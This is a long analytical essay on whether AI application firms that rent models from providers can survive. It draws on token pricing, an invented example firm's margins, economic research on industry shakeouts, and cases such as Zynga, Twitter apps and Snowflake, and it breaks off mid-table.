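# Can companies built on rented AI models last? Margins, suppliers and the record of earlier technology shakeouts

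## What these firms buy, what they sell, and what would count as lasting

An AI application firm sells a finished AI product, such as a coding assistant or a tool for reviewing contracts, built on a model it gets from another company. The supplier is usually a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains large AI models and sells access to them. This arrangement lets a small team sell a product whose most expensive component it could not afford to build. But the supplier sets the price of the team's largest expense, can cut off its access, and often sells a competing product. Founders, investors and model providers disagree about whether application firms can last.

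### One request, from the user to the model and back

Suppose a lawyer pays $100 a month for a contract-review product. She uploads a 15,000-word supply agreement and asks which clauses let the other side end it. The application firm's software starts with steps that don't use an AI model. It checks her account, extracts the text from the file, adds instructions that the firm's staff wrote in advance, and perhaps fetches her office's standard terms for comparison. It then sends this material in one message to the model provider through an API (application programming interface), which connects the firm's software to the model and lets the provider meter the firm's usage.

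The provider runs the message through its model on specialised chips in a data centre and sends the answer back the same way. The application firm's software can then check that the quoted clauses appear in the contract and format the answer for the lawyer. If the product works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, this exchange may happen dozens of times for one instruction, and each round usually resends much of the earlier material.

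The lawyer pays the application firm a flat subscription, the application firm pays the provider for each request, and the provider buys chips and power or rents computing from a cloud company. In *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay on who will profit from AI, Narayanan and Kapur point out that OpenAI and Anthropic often rent their computing from companies they compete with. Buying from a rival is common at more than one level of this industry.

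Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word in English, and they quote prices per million tokens. Input tokens, which the customer sends, normally cost less than output tokens, which the model generates, so any single price is an average of the two. The lawyer's contract is roughly 20,000 tokens, so at an average of $5 per million, her question costs the application firm about ten cents.

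### The example firm

Ten cents is small beside a $100 subscription, but she may ask 500 such questions a month, or about 23 each working day. An invented company, the example firm, illustrates the effect on a company's accounts. It has 10,000 customers, who each pay $100 a month and use an average of 10 million tokens a month.

| | Per customer, per month | All 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $1,000,000 |
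| Model bill (10 million tokens at $5 per million) | $50 | $500,000 |
| Other direct costs (hosting, payment fees, support) | $10 | $100,000 |
| Left over | $40 | $400,000 |

The model bill is what the firm pays to run models, calculated as tokens used times price per token. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the model bill and the other direct costs of serving customers, here (1,000,000 − 500,000 − 100,000) ÷ 1,000,000, or 40%. The remaining $400,000 still has to cover engineers' and salespeople's salaries, rent and advertising before the firm makes a profit. According to Narayanan and Kapur, established sellers of business software have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because one more copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. The example firm, by contrast, spends $60 a month to serve each additional customer.

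### From one rented model to a model of one's own

The simplest application firm sends every request to one model from one provider. Many firms use routing, sending each request to the cheapest model that handles it well enough. A question about where to find a menu option can go to a small, cheap model, while the supply agreement goes to a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in application firms, wrote in August 2025 that many of the leading ones already used routing. Some hide from users which model is answering, which lets them move traffic to cheaper ones.

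Routing works better when there are more models to choose from. Many of the cheap ones are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* (Bersin, 2026) names GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi, Mistral and IBM's Granite as free alternatives to the frontier providers. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens in a mid-2026 snapshot of OpenRouter, a service through which developers switch between models from many providers. Tunguz adds that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy. Its users have already chosen to shop around, so the figure probably overstates how far ordinary application firms have moved to open-weight models.

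Firms at the far end run their own model. Most take an open-weight model and continue training it on their own tasks, a process called post-training. The coding tool Cursor is the best-known case. The blogger Singh recounts that it paid Anthropic and OpenAI for years while both marketed rival tools to its customers. It then built its own model, Composer, from open weights, and used 85% of the total computing for its own training. A firm that runs its own model no longer depends on a model provider, but it depends more on a hosting company. In *The Untrainable*, the investor Sarah Guo, who publishes as saranormous, observes that the best AI companies concentrate their traffic on one or two hosts because reliable service and guaranteed access to scarce chips are harder to find than a low price.

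### How the business arose, and the word "wrapper"

The trade in rented language models began in June 2020, when OpenAI opened an API to its GPT-3 models. OpenAI (2020) described the API as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface and gave three reasons for renting the models out instead of publishing them: sales would pay for research, few companies could run models that large, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the API but could not recall a published model. Nine months later, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications running on GPT-3 and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. Jasper, a tool for writing marketing copy, was among the early successes. Sacra's *OpenAI API Enabled Rapid AI Apps* describes how the company paid OpenAI per generation and put its own effort into templates, editing and distribution.

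Programmers had long used "wrapper" for a thin layer of code around someone else's program. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, similar products multiplied, and the word became an insult for them. Command AI's *How to differentiate a thin GPT wrapper from a THICK GPT wrapper* (2023) gives an early definition of the new sense, a product where "the vast majority of the magic comes from an LLM" (a large language model) and which is therefore easy to copy. People "constantly derided" such companies in 2023, according to the newsletter Latent Space (2024). *Long Live the Wrapper*, from the venture firm GV, connects the insult with an older belief among technology investors that value collects in the deepest layer, close to whatever is hardest to build.

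By 2026 the application firms had spread well beyond marketing copy. Cursor and Devin serve programmers, Harvey serves law firms, Sierra sells customer-service agents, and Kuse and many others sell office tools. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions, and most American doctors now open it every day, according to Guo.

### Absorbed by the model, or paid for the customer

Leaders of two companies that supply these firms' models have warned that such businesses are vulnerable. In April 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the 20VC podcast (*Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*) that start-ups could bet either that models would stand still or that they would improve, and told those making the first bet that "we're going to steamroll you". Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave similar advice on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in early 2026, in remarks reposted by Infinity Compliance. "You shouldn't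 be just a wrapper", he told founders, because if a firm adds only a little prompting or interface, "anyone can eat that revenue". The newsletter writer Beliūnas (2026) goes further in *Build Where AI Labs Can’t Follow*, predicting that OpenAI and Anthropic will take over any AI product "that gets better when their models do".

Altman's advice is in tension with Beliūnas's forecast, since Altman was urging founders to build products that improve along with the models. Beliūnas himself writes that the strongest application firms gain with every new release. The two can probably be reconciled by asking what else the product needs. The provider can offer the same thing if a better model is enough by itself to improve the product, but it lacks part of what is needed if the improvement also depends on a client's records or a place in the client's approval process.

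According to Guo, model providers are absorbing functions that application firms used to build around the models by training them into the models themselves. These functions include looking up documents, choosing between cheap and expensive calls, and using other software. Narayanan and Kapur explain the commercial pressure on providers. Frontier models perform similarly, buyers can compare them on public benchmarks, and switching between them costs little. Economists expect sellers of identical goods to undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, a result called the Bertrand paradox. Providers that have spent heavily on training cannot earn the money back at that price, so they move into finished products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, which users find harder to swap. Because models are so similar, an application firm can switch suppliers, but its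 supplier also has a reason to enter its market.

Those who back the application firms reply that customers are buying more than a capable model. "Models themselves simply aren't products or platforms", a16z wrote in 2025, and in a later note it called the idea that models will subsume the applications "a bad assumption". An essay in Fortune (2026) advises start-ups to become "operationally embedded" in their customers' approvals, compliance systems and purchasing, so that removing them "becomes painful". Guo bases her argument on permission and accountability. A model does not hold the professional licence or the client's files, and nobody can sue it when the answer is wrong. A firm that has passed the security review and signed the contract has an advantage that more computing power cannot provide.

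Both camps have money at stake, so their concessions are more informative than their slogans. Altman and Amodei sell models and also finished products that compete with their customers', while a16z and Guo own shares in application firms. Guo accepts that "the thin wrapper layer really is being absorbed", and Beliūnas exempts firms that own their customers' records or outcomes. They still disagree about how many firms have something the provider lacks, and how long those firms can keep it.

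The evidence on that point is mixed. In *O Moat, Where Art Thou?*, Haldar sums up the start-ups' defence as "Capability is not access", but also notes that providers are hiring engineers to work inside customers' businesses. Providers can pay for those engineers from token sales, while a start-up has to fund its own. Narayanan and Kapur find that providers face a barrier too, because the business data that would tie a customer to them mostly sits in established systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where they cannot easily reach it. Start-ups face the same barrier, so it may protect the older software companies more than the new ones.

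### Three tests of lasting

Fast growth is weak evidence that one of these firms will last, because rented models make fast growth common. The payments company Stripe found that the median firm among the 100 leading AI companies of 2024 took 11.5 months to reach $1 million in annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve), compared with 15 months for leading software firms in 2018. Zhu (祝, 2026) reports these figures in *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* ("Users and revenue, yet AI apps are not a good business"), an investigation for the Chinese outlet LatePost that is largely about firms that grew quickly and then stalled. A firm counts as lasting here if it passes three tests.

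The first is a positive gross margin without subsidy. Customers' payments must cover the model bill and other direct costs, including the cost of serving free users. They must do so at prices the supplier would go on charging, without introductory credits or investors funding sales below cost. The example firm passes with a 40% margin if its $5 per million is an ordinary price and it has no free users. That is better than the average of about 25% that the investment firm Bessemer found among 20 fast-growing AI companies.

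A firm must also be able to survive the loss of any one supplier, whether a model provider or a host. Its product must still work well enough for customers to keep it, and the replacement's price must leave a positive margin. Suppliers have always been able to withdraw access. In 2020 OpenAI reviewed each application before launch and reserved the right to end access. Governments can also cut off access, as the US government did with Anthropic's model Fable in June 2026. The investor Tunguz describes software companies responding with calls not to rely on a single model. In *The Wrapper Won*, Bartak (2026) reports replacing the model under his product, Orbyt, twice, once because of a government order, and says that nothing broke. But he is promoting a small company, and a product tuned more closely to one model might be harder to switch. The loss can also be gradual. Nathan Lambert, who writes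 Interconnects, expects providers to bring their best models to the API later than to their own products.

The last test is whether customers stay when a rival, or the supplier itself, offers the same function. A good margin does not guarantee that they will, as a Chinese thesis-writing tool in Zhu's investigation shows. In 2023 each paper cost the company 0.1 or 0.2 yuan to generate and sold for about 70 yuan, and the company made a net profit of around 50% on revenue of roughly 10 million yuan. By 2025 the chatbots Kimi and DeepSeek were writing long texts cheaply or free, and the tool's revenue fell from tens of thousands of yuan a day to nothing.

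The example firm's financial accounts show only whether it passes the first of these tests. Even with a 40% margin, its product could fail the day one provider closes the firm's account, and its 10,000 customers could leave for the provider's own version at $20 a month.

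## Starting from the record: how many firms survived earlier technology booms

An outsider judging whether an application firm will last needs a base rate, the share of firms in a similar position that lasted. Founders of competing firms can usually explain why their own will last, but they cannot all be right, and studying one firm closely doesn't show how many of them will be wrong. The outsider can then adjust her estimate up or down from the base rate using what she learns about the firm itself, such as its margin or its contracts.

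No earlier industry closely matches AI. Economists know most about booms in manufacturing, mostly in the United States, because old trade directories list producers year by year, so researchers can date each firm's entry and exit. Those histories can still provide a starting estimate of how many firms survive, provided one checks which causes of the earlier outcomes are also present in AI.

### Four crowded industries

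Gort and Klepper published the founding study in 1982, covering 46 major new products. They found that the number of producers typically climbed for years and then dropped sharply to a lower level, which economists call a shakeout. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) notes that an industry's output usually keeps growing while its firms disappear, so survivors and newcomers must be taking over the business of those that leave. *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998) adds data up to 1991 and finds the same patterns. Shakeouts are common but not certain. *Explaining the Shakeout Process* (Tong, 2007) reports that Klepper and Miller went back to 16 of the 46 products and found shakeouts in nine.

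Klepper spent much of his later career trying to identify every firm that ever entered four American industries. The table gives his counts for three of them.

| Product | Most producers | Later count | Share of peak | Entry after the rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 in 1909 | 9 in 1941 | 3% | 15 firms from 1923 to 1966 |
| Tyres | 278 in 1922 | 49 in 1950 | 18% | about 2 firms a year from 1926 |
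| Televisions | 105, around 1949 | 21 | 20% | almost none after 1957 |

The fourth, penicillin, followed a similar course after the Second World War. Prices fell and output rose there too, according to *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* (Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi, 2014).

Car manufacturers had the worst odds of survival. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) counts 82 new firms in 1907 alone. By 1910 more firms were leaving the industry than entering it, and after 1930 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made over 80% of its output. Someone who correctly predicted in 1909 how many cars Americans would buy, but picked a manufacturer at random, had at best a one-in-thirty chance of choosing one that still made cars in 1941.

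The fall in the number of producers also understates how many firms closed, because new firms replace some of those that leave. Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, count 122 tyre makers in 1929, 156 fewer than at the peak seven years earlier. But about 66 firms had entered in between, so roughly 222 must have left.

### From an exit rate to a chance of survival

An exit rate is the share of firms active at the start of a year that leave during it. If the rate stays constant, the share of firms remaining after *n* years is (1 − exit rate)ⁿ. At 15% a year, 85% of firms survive the first year, 85% of those survive the second, and 44% of the original firms remain after five years.

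An annual exit rate of 15% is realistic for a firm that joins a boom late. Buenstorf and Klepper found that just over 56% of the 249 firms that began making tyres between 1917 and 1922 lasted less than five years, which is equivalent to a constant exit rate of about 15% a year. Across all tyre makers, the rate was lower before the boom's peak and higher after it.

| Annual exit rate | Where it comes from | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
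|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | all tyre makers, 1905–1922 | 67% | 45% |
| 15% | matches tyre firms that entered 1917–1922 | 44% | 20% |
| 19.7% | all tyre makers, 1922–1930 | 33% | 11% |

The formula is a simplification because exit rates fall as firms age. According to Tong, more than half of new entrants commonly leave within five to ten years, and the exit rate falls after the early years. Suppose 25% of firms leave in each of the first two years and 8% a year after that. After five years 44% remain, as in the formula, but after ten years 29% remain instead of 20%. An application firm that has survived its first few years should therefore get a higher survival estimate than one that opened last month.

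Firms that leave an industry have not always failed, either. Jovanovic and Tse observe that firms which exit during a shakeout have often sold themselves to others in the same business. Shareholders may be content with a sale, but customers won't be if the buyer shuts down the product they use. The 44% figure can therefore be too pessimistic for an investor and about right for a hospital choosing a supplier.

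The base rate also limits how high good news about a single firm should push its estimated chance of survival. As a hypothetical example, suppose long contracts were twice as common among firms that survived five years as among those that did not. With a base rate of 44%, the odds of survival are 44 to 56. Learning that a firm has long contracts doubles the odds to 88 to 56, a 61% chance. If the industry is already in a shakeout like the one in tyres, and the base rate is 33%, the same contracts raise the estimate only to about 50%.

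### Why the numbers fell

Whether these rates apply to AI depends on what caused them, and economists disagree about that.

In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), Jovanovic and MacDonald attribute shakeouts to a single large invention. They argue that new technology draws firms into an industry, and that firms that then fail to use it have to leave. They fitted their model to the American tyre industry and concluded that the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine for blending rubber with chemicals, caused the wave of exits, and that growth in car sales did not explain it.

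The mixer is an unconvincing explanation for the shakeout. Buenstorf and Klepper note that a supplier patented it and sold it in several sizes to tyre and rubber producers, and that mixing was only one of five stages of tyre-making, each costing about the same. It is hard to see why a machine that any firm could buy, and that handled only one stage, would drive out more than half the firms in the industry. Hünermund and colleagues add that in this model firms enter in one burst and leave in another, whereas the number of tyre makers kept falling for 16 years.

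Utterback and Suárez (1993) attribute shakeouts to the emergence of a dominant design. At first nobody knows what a car or a typewriter should be like, so many firms can survive by trying different versions. Once one version wins, firms committed to the others drop out, and competition shifts to making the winning version cheaply, which favours a few large producers. If this were the whole explanation, product innovation should decline as the shakeout starts. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, checked this in the four industries. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, product innovation did start to decline at about the right time in cars and tyres, but increased after the shakeout had begun in televisions and penicillin. Klepper and Simons also thought some of the supposed dominant designs had arrived at the wrong time.

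Klepper's own explanation needs no single event. In a simplified form of his model, a firm's profit in a given year is

profit = [p − c + a·g(r)] × Q − r − m

Here p is the market price, c is the unit cost common to all firms, r is what the firm spends on research, g(r) is the cut in unit cost from that spending, a is how good the firm is at research, Q is its output and m is the cost of expanding. The firm pays for research once but saves money on every unit it sells. A method that takes a dollar off the cost of a tyre is worth a million dollars to a firm making a million tyres and ten thousand dollars to a firm making ten thousand. So the larger firm does more research, earns a better margin and grows further. Competitors can copy each improvement a year later, but by then the larger firm has made another. As the big firms expand, the price falls until no newcomer can enter at a profit,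 and then the smallest and newest firms begin to leave.

Klepper and Simons concluded that a gradual process of this kind, in which some early firms build a growing lead, fitted the four industries better than either a single invention or a dominant design. Klepper was testing his own theory, which is a reason for some caution. But according to AcaWiki, he and Simons acknowledged that none of the three theories, including his, predicted everything. Research on the product mattered as well as research on making it cheaply, which his original theory had not predicted.

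Other research asks why so many firms entered in the first place. Geroski and Mazzucato (2000), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Industry Populations*, fitted four simple models to 93 years of data on American car makers. The model in which a bigger market supports more firms did badly, because the number of producers fell while the market grew. A contagion model fitted best. In it, an unexpected burst of entry persuades others that the newcomers must know something, so they enter too. This resembles a speculative bubble, and if the model is right, the number of start-ups in a field is weak evidence that there is room for them.

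Heavy entry into a market predicts heavy exit later. In all 16 products that Klepper and Miller studied, exits rose and fell with earlier entries, whether or not there was a shakeout. Tong puts the average correlation at 0.80, with an average lag of three years.

Jovanovic and Tse report that, among the eight products for which Gort and Klepper had price data, the shakeout came sooner where the product's price had been falling faster. Eight products is a very small sample, but the pattern may be relevant to AI, which is also young and changing quickly. Their explanation is that firms tend to leave when their equipment needs replacing, and rapid progress makes that happen sooner. American airlines that closed were flying aircraft 17 years old on average, against 10.4 years for the survivors. Application firms own little equipment, so this explanation may not apply to them.

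### Who was left

Early entrants to the tyre and television industries had about a 10% chance of becoming leaders, compared with about 1% for late entrants. Klepper gives the counts in the lecture slides *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*. In tyres, 11 of the 105 firms that entered between 1901 and 1911 became leaders, but only 5 of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925 did. In televisions, 7 of the 72 entrants from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, as did 1 of the 84 from the next nine years. Leaders also did nearly all the important research. Klepper credits other firms with only one and a half of the 24 major American television innovations between 1946 and 1979. Klepper and Simons (2000), in *The Making of an Oligopoly*, found that earlier and larger tyre makers also stayed in business longer.

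Even so, nine out of ten early entrants never became market leaders. Experience in a related trade helped to distinguish those that did. When television began, there were 265 American radio makers, and the ones that moved into television tended to be large, long established and already selling radios for the home. Among the entrants, firms with these traits also tended to survive longer. RCA, Zenith, Philco and Motorola all entered television from radio. Penicillin's early leaders were drug and chemical companies, and the early leaders in tyres had made other rubber goods.

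The car industry fits the pattern less neatly, because several of its first leaders, such as Locomobile, later lost their place. Many of the firms that overtook them were spin-offs, companies founded by people who had left an existing car maker. In semiconductors, Intel and its contemporaries replaced the electronics companies that had led at the start, and their founders had also usually learned the business at existing firms.

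This evidence is discouraging for AI application start-ups. The closest equivalents of the radio makers are established software companies, which already know the customer, and model providers, which already know the technology. Judging by the historical record, a start-up whose founders came from one of these groups is more likely to survive than one whose founders did not. Entering early will not make up for lacking that background if many competitors entered just as early.

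### Lasers and the protection of separate markets

The American laser industry went about 35 years without a shakeout. Lasers first went on sale in the early 1960s, and the number of producers was still rising in the mid-1990s. Klepper and Thompson (2003), in *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure*, explain such long growth by treating an industry as a collection of small, separate submarkets. A firm grows by entering new submarkets and leaves the industry when the ones it serves disappear. Cutting sheet steel, performing eye surgery and reading barcodes each needed a different type of laser, and few firms made any one type. No submarket was large enough to repay the research race that Klepper described, so small firms could last because nobody had a reason to outspend them.

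The number of American laser producers fell from 172 in 1996 to 87 in 2007, according to *Science and industry evolution* (Buenstorf and Heinisch, 2018). *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper) traces the decline to the diode-pumped solid-state laser, an improved design that spread from the late 1980s and could do the work of several other kinds. Once one product could serve many uses, its market was big enough to justify heavy research, and its makers went on to take customers from the specialists as well.

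Buenstorf and Klepper find a similar sequence in tyres, over just a few years. The cord tyre, built from strong parallel threads, lasted longer than the ordinary fabric tyre but cost more, and at first it sold mainly for trucks. In 1917 only ten firms made it, and it had 10% of sales. Some firms held back because nobody knew how widely it would be adopted, which left customers for new entrants. Cords reached 48% of sales by 1922, and by 1925 nearly every tyre sold was a cord. The new submarket first attracted many entrants and then became almost the whole industry, which benefited the large firms that had entered it early.

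The German laser industry has had no shakeout. Buenstorf and Heinisch followed 184 firms over the industry's first 50 years and found that the number in business levelled off in the late 1990s and stayed there, as new firms, many of them from universities, replaced those that failed or were sold.

### How far AI applications fit the pattern

Nearly all of this evidence comes from manufacturing. The most similar precedent is the online marketplace, a software business that took little capital to start. Beraja and Buera (2025) mention in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* that thousands appeared in the late 1990s and a sharp shakeout soon followed.

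Beraja and Buera also looked at 155 digital and AI industries, using a database of American firms that had raised venture capital. In almost all of them, the number of active firms peaked only in recent years. That might be the true peak, or it might appear only because the data end there. They pay more attention to differences in firm size. In their model, a large gap between big and small firms means that newcomers are betting on a small chance of taking most of the market, which leads to a sharp shakeout that leaves a few large firms. In the median digital or AI industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was 40 times as large as one at the 10th. For the American car industry at its peak, the ratio was 33. On this measure, the new industries look at least as prone to concentration as cars were, though the gap may be wider because firms that take venture capital have usually promised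 to grow very large.

Application firms began entering the market in large numbers in late 2022. If Klepper and Miller's three-year lag held for them, closures would have become common from about 2026.

Klepper's research advantage applies to AI as well. Suppose the example firm could spend $1 million on engineering to answer the same questions with 10% fewer tokens. That would save $5 per customer per month, or $600,000 a year across its 10,000 customers, so the project would lose $400,000 in its first year. A competitor with 100,000 customers and the same costs would save $6 million and come out $5 million ahead. It could cut its monthly price by a few dollars and still earn more per customer than before, while the example firm would have to fund a matching cut from its existing margin. Post-training its own model would be a much larger project of the same type.

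But the biggest improvements in these products come from the supplier, and every application firm can rent the new model the day it is released. The model resembles the Banbury mixer, which gave no tyre maker a lead over another because all of them could buy it. Unlike the mixer's maker, however, model providers can reserve an improvement for their own products at first. Firms built on another company's platform are better precedents for that problem.

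Scale matters less in other ways. A car factory spreads a huge fixed cost over more cars as it grows. The example firm's cost stays at $60 per customer however many customers it adds, and a much bigger rival would pay about the same unless it negotiated a discount or did the engineering to lower the cost. According to Hünermund and colleagues, MacDonald has remarked that economies of scale like those in his model tend to matter less in services.

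Entry is also unlikely to stop as it did for cars, tyres and televisions. In Klepper's process, entry stops once no newcomer can reach a competitive cost. A team that can rent a frontier model by the token starts with the same component as everyone else, and it can try again next year with a better one. The number of AI application firms might therefore hold steady for a long time, as it has for German laser makers. That would do little to protect any particular firm, because new competitors would keep arriving.

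How separate the markets are may matter most. Legal review, clinical questions and customer service now look rather like eye surgery and sheet steel did in the laser business, with different buyers, rules and kinds of error. While that lasts, a specialist can stay small and survive. The warning sign would be one general product starting to win customers in several professions at once, because that kind of product set off the exits in lasers and tyres.

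For a newly founded application firm, 44% is a reasonable first estimate of its chance of surviving five years. I would treat 67%, the rate among tyre makers before their peak, as the ceiling for a firm in a protected niche with experienced founders. If a general product has begun to absorb the niche, the 33% rate from the shakeout years is a safer first estimate.

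## What happened to earlier firms built on another company's platform or network

The tyre and car makers behind those survival rates mostly bought rubber, steel and machinery from suppliers that did not also sell tyres and cars. An application firm rents its main component, the AI model, from a company that may want the same customers. Some firms in personal computers, telephone service and social networks were in the same position. The evidence on them comes from case histories and studies of single platforms, so it cannot replace 44% as a first estimate of five-year survival, but it helps in judging whether a particular firm's chances are higher or lower.

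### Personal computers: thin margins, but a supplier that needed its customers

IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, but had exclusive rights to neither. Compaq and then hundreds of other companies bought the same two parts and sold machines that ran the same programs. These companies were in effect renting compatibility from Intel and Microsoft, and any competitor could do the same.

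PC makers' margins fell quickly. Compaq's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from about 43% in 1990 to about 24% in 1993, after a price war with cheaper makers. Dell, perhaps the most efficient PC maker, had a gross margin of 18% in the year to January 2005, while Intel's was about 58%. Microsoft's operating margin, which also subtracts research, sales and administration, was about 37%.

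The suppliers also used their position to change the terms. In 1999 the trial judge in the US antitrust case against Microsoft found that it had raised the price of Windows 95 to match Windows 98 just before releasing the newer version, so staying with the old one no longer saved money. He also found that IBM, which sold a rival operating system and office software, received its Windows 95 licence fifteen minutes before the launch event. In 2003 Intel launched Centrino, a brand that laptop makers could use only if they bought Intel's processor, supporting chips and Wi-Fi part together. Fontana and Greenstein (2020), in *Centrino and the Restructuring of WI-FI Supply*, interpret the launch as a platform leader's attempt to reorganise its supply chain.

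Most computer makers closed or were bought. Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq in 2002, Lenovo bought IBM's PC business in 2005 and Acer bought Gateway in 2007. But Lenovo, HP and Dell still sell more than half of the world's PCs. Their margins were well below the example firm's 40%, but they lasted because they were large, had their own corporate customers and sold something Microsoft did not make. Microsoft earned its licence fee only when somebody sold a computer, and it did not sell one of its own until 2012.

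Software firms on the same platform had less protection. Netscape's web browser ran on Windows, and Microsoft began giving away its own browser with the operating system. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) lists Netscape among the partners that Microsoft "extinguished".

### Telephone lines leased by order of the law

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 forced the local telephone monopolies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, at prices that regulators based on cost. Some leased only the copper wire to a customer's home and connected it to their own equipment. Others leased everything, including the switches that connect calls, and added little more than a brand, billing and customer service.

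The law worked as intended for a while. The new carriers' share of American phone lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to about 18% at the end of 2004, when around 17 million lines used the fully leased arrangement. The arrangement depended on a regulation that the incumbents were fighting in court, and a federal appeals court struck the regulation down in March 2004. Four months later AT&T, then a long-distance company that sold local service over leased lines, stopped seeking new household customers. The regulator then gave carriers about a year to move their customers off the leased switches. In 2005 AT&T sold itself to SBC, one of the companies it had been leasing from. Verizon, another incumbent, bought AT&T's rival MCI soon afterwards.

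Carriers that leased only the copper ran into financial trouble instead. Covad, NorthPoint and Rhythms borrowed heavily to put broadband equipment in the incumbents' buildings. Covad lost about $1.4 billion in 2000 on revenue of roughly $160 million. Verizon withdrew from an agreed merger with NorthPoint in November 2000. NorthPoint filed for bankruptcy in January 2001, and its network shut down in March, cutting off about 100,000 customers. Rhythms also failed. Covad went through bankruptcy in 2001, its bondholders gave up $1.4 billion of debt, and it continued as a smaller business until a private equity firm bought it in 2008.

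Independent internet providers flourished on dial-up because customers could reach them with an ordinary local call, and there were several thousand in the late 1990s. To offer broadband, they had to buy a connection from the telephone company, which by then sold internet access itself. In August 2005 the regulator stopped requiring telephone companies to sell that connection to independents. Some small providers had already sued, complaining that AT&T's wholesale price was too high and its retail price too low for them to compete. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals has no duty to set prices that leave them a profit margin.

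The example firm could face much the same squeeze. It pays its model provider $50 a month to serve each customer, and the provider could sell that customer its own product for $20. EarthLink, one of the largest independent internet providers with about 5 million customers in the early 2000s, survived by moving into network services for businesses and merged into Windstream in 2017.

Regulated access can therefore support a large industry, but its firms last only as long as the regulation unless they use the time to build something of their own. The American carriers also show that some markets have almost no second supplier, since most homes had one copper line, owned by one company.

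### Zynga on Facebook

Zynga made free games such as *FarmVille* and sold virtual goods to a small fraction of the players. Facebook gave it an audience and a login system. At first it also gave Zynga free advertising, by letting the games post notices to players' friends. *FarmVille* had more than 80 million monthly players in early 2010. When Zynga went public in December 2011 at a valuation of about $7 billion, over 90% of its revenue came through Facebook.

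By then the terms had changed twice. In March 2010 Facebook stopped games from sending those notices, so Zynga had to buy more of its audience. Two months later Zynga signed a five-year agreement to take payment in Facebook's own currency, from which Facebook kept 30%. *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) cites that 30% as a way for a platform owner to squeeze its partners without competing with them. The same fee would take $30 of each $100 subscription from the example firm and cut its margin from $40 to $10.

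Facebook's share of sales barely affected Zynga's published gross margin, which stayed at around 70% because Zynga counted as revenue only the money left after Facebook took its share. An investor who looked only at margin would have missed the later fall in daily users, from 72 million in mid-2012 to 27 million at the end of 2013. Annual revenue also fell, from $1.28 billion to $873 million. Facebook had changed how it displayed games, but players were also moving to phones, where Zynga was weak, and it is hard to say how much of the loss each caused. A revised agreement allowed Facebook to make its own games from March 2013.

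Zynga survived because it had raised enough cash to start again. It lost money for years while it bought makers of mobile games. Apple and Google also took up to 30% of mobile sales, so Zynga's costs per sale did not fall much, but it now sold through two platforms instead of one. By 2021 its revenue was $2.8 billion, and in 2022 Take-Two, a larger games company, bought it for about $12.7 billion.

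### Independent Twitter apps

In Twitter's early years, many people read it through apps made by other companies, such as Twitterrific and Tweetbot. These companies depended on Twitter for access to its posts. That access was their largest input and it was free, so their margins showed no sign of trouble.

In 2010 Twitter bought one of the independent apps for reading and posting tweets and made it the official iPhone app. In March 2011 it told developers to stop building products that reproduced the main Twitter experience, and in August 2012 it capped most such apps at 100,000 users. Once a firm reaches such a cap, it can grow only by charging each customer more, and the makers of Tweetbot priced their Mac version at $20, a high price for such an app. In 2018 Twitter withdrew the service that let the apps update instantly. In January 2023 it cut them off without notice, and a week later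 it changed its rules to forbid substitutes for its own apps. Tweetbot and Twitterrific had sold annual subscriptions, and their makers had to ask customers to forgo refunds.

Meerkat, an app for broadcasting live video to Twitter followers, declined faster. Zhu's *Friends or foes?* (2019) reports that it disappeared after Twitter bought a competitor, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to users' contact lists. Its maker then built a different video app that did not need Twitter.

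Hootsuite, which companies use to manage their social media accounts, outlasted all of these. It worked with Facebook and LinkedIn as well as Twitter, and businesses paid for scheduling and approval tools that Twitter's official app did not offer. In 2011, Twitter had named Hootsuite as the kind of product it wanted developers to build.

### Snowflake: a tenant of three competitors

Snowflake stores companies' data and runs their analyses on it. It owns no data centres and rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell competing products. It has relied on rented computing since the mid-2010s, when it served its first customers on Amazon's cloud. Judged only on its supply arrangements, it looks as exposed as an AI application firm.

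Snowflake's gross margin was 46% in the year to January 2019, similar to that of many application firms now. It rose substantially over the next five years. The figures below are for Snowflake's main product and use the company's preferred adjusted measure, which excludes costs such as shares given to staff.

| Period | Adjusted product gross margin |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2021 | 69% |
| Year to January 2022 | 74% |
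| Year to January 2023 | 75% |
| Year to January 2024 | 78% |
| Year to January 2025 | 76% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 76% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 72.6% |

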